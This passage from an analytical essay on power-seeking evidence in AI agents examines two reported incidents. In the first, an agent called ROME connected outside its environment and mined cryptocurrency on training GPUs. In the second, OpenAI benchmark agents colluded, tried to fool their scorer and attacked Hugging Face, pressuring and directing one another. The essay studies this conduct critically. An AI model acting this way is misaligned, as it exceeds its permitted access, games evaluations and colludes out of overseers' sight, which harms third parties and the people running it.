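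The same problem affects any test in which the instructions call for the behaviour being tested. If a prompt tells a model to get administrator access and it does, we learn that it can follow instructions. If the prompt tells it to imagine having a single goal and stopping at nothing, it may be playing a ruthless machine from a story. A refusal is also hard to interpret, since the model may be playing a responsible assistant, as GPT-4o may have been when Thorstad asked it about curing cancer.

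Song and colleagues say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power, and suggest using their measure for a preliminary search for influential actions. That seems sensible. An overseer could look more closely when empowerment rises suddenly, but would still need to find out why the agent acted as it did.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

Better evidence would be an agent acquiring something that nobody had asked for and that its task didn't require. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper about an Alibaba-linked agent called ROME, describes a case like this. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about traffic from the team's training servers. The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an intruder, but the alarms recurred and coincided with periods when the agent was running code.

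The researchers found that the agent had opened a connection to a computer outside its permitted environment and had used some of the GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts contained no instructions to do either, and neither was necessary for the tasks.

Mining cryptocurrency turns compute into money, so ROME seems to have used one supposed hub to reach another. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case with warnings that powerful AI systems will have "convergent instrumental goals". Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) explains that an agent might want cryptocurrency to set up a business or exchange funds. Both articles describe an attempt at mining, but according to the researchers, the mining did divert computing capacity from training and raise their costs.

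It is much less clear that ROME wanted money. The researchers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training, but they don't identify a goal that it served. They also don't report how often the agent mined or where the coins went. Coins would be useful to the agent only if it could spend them before the training run ended, or if a later copy could find the wallet's key. An agent that wanted compute to think for longer would have had little reason to use it for mining.

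People who break into cloud servers often use them to mine cryptocurrency, and a language model has probably read many descriptions of this. ROME might simply have repeated the pattern while trying out commands during training, without any plan for the proceeds. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the reported facts about as well as the idea that ROME was seeking resources.

ROME could complete its tasks without mining, so mining wasn't a bottleneck for them. That makes this case a better candidate for hub-seeking than the logins. To confirm it, we would need to know what the agent was trying to do, for example from its reasoning just before it started mining or from what it did with any coins it received.

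### The attack on Hugging Face

Much more is known about the motives of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The agents were supposed to work separately, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join the attack.

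Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to use couldn't get them into the software. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags and fail them for cheating. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

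Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Finding legitimate solutions seems to have mattered less, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had none. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) also says that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason agents gave for joining. Their other reasons included solving specific tasks and getting shared infrastructure or credentials.

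The agents' instructions partly explain this, since their benchmark task was to break into software. But nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and their reasoning showed they knew that doing so was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. They expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help one another.

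Information about the scorer was useful to agents with many different tasks, so within the benchmark it was a bit like a hub. But all of these agents had the same kind of goal, a passing score, and the information would be useless to an agent whose goal was to deliver parcels or prove theorems. The agents treated it as a bottleneck for one narrow goal, which is only weak evidence that they would seek things that are useful for most goals.

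The agents were worried about a check that they had inferred from a paper about the benchmark. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the bottleneck wasn't real and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. An agent acts on its own model of the environment, so it may put a lot of effort into getting past a bottleneck that doesn't exist.

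In a post from Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot. A reader suggested in a comment that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. This is probably right about most of the agents, but it isn't very reassuring, because credentials and outside computers have many other uses even if an agent acquires them only to pass a test.

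The agents also gained influence over one another. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent around 10% of the assignments that agents gave each other while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. It believed it couldn't pass by itself, because it had already seen its flag and thought the scorer would penalize it for that. Influence was useful to it because other agents could do things that it couldn't. But it mostly used its influence to look for ways to fool the scorer, so we can't tell whether it would have sought influence with a different goal.

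Some of what the agents did fits poorly with self-preservation, one of the convergent values on Bostrom's list. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, or that ended their runs, because the results might help the others. Agents acting as recruiters often approached agents with little budget left, and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. The agents that volunteered usually had little to lose, so their choices may have been reasonable if they cared about the group's success.

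Activity directed at Hugging Face dropped sharply on 12 July, after the agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer. If they had valued access to Hugging Face as a hub, we would expect them to keep trying to hold on to it. But many runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at around the same time. This could partly explain the drop, which makes it weaker evidence that the agents did not value the access as a hub.

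The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and these agents were often unreliable. They also couldn't run new tests on the main model, which was internal to OpenAI. Giving it similar tasks that it could solve honestly would have been a good way to find out whether it looks for credentials and helpers when it doesn't need them.
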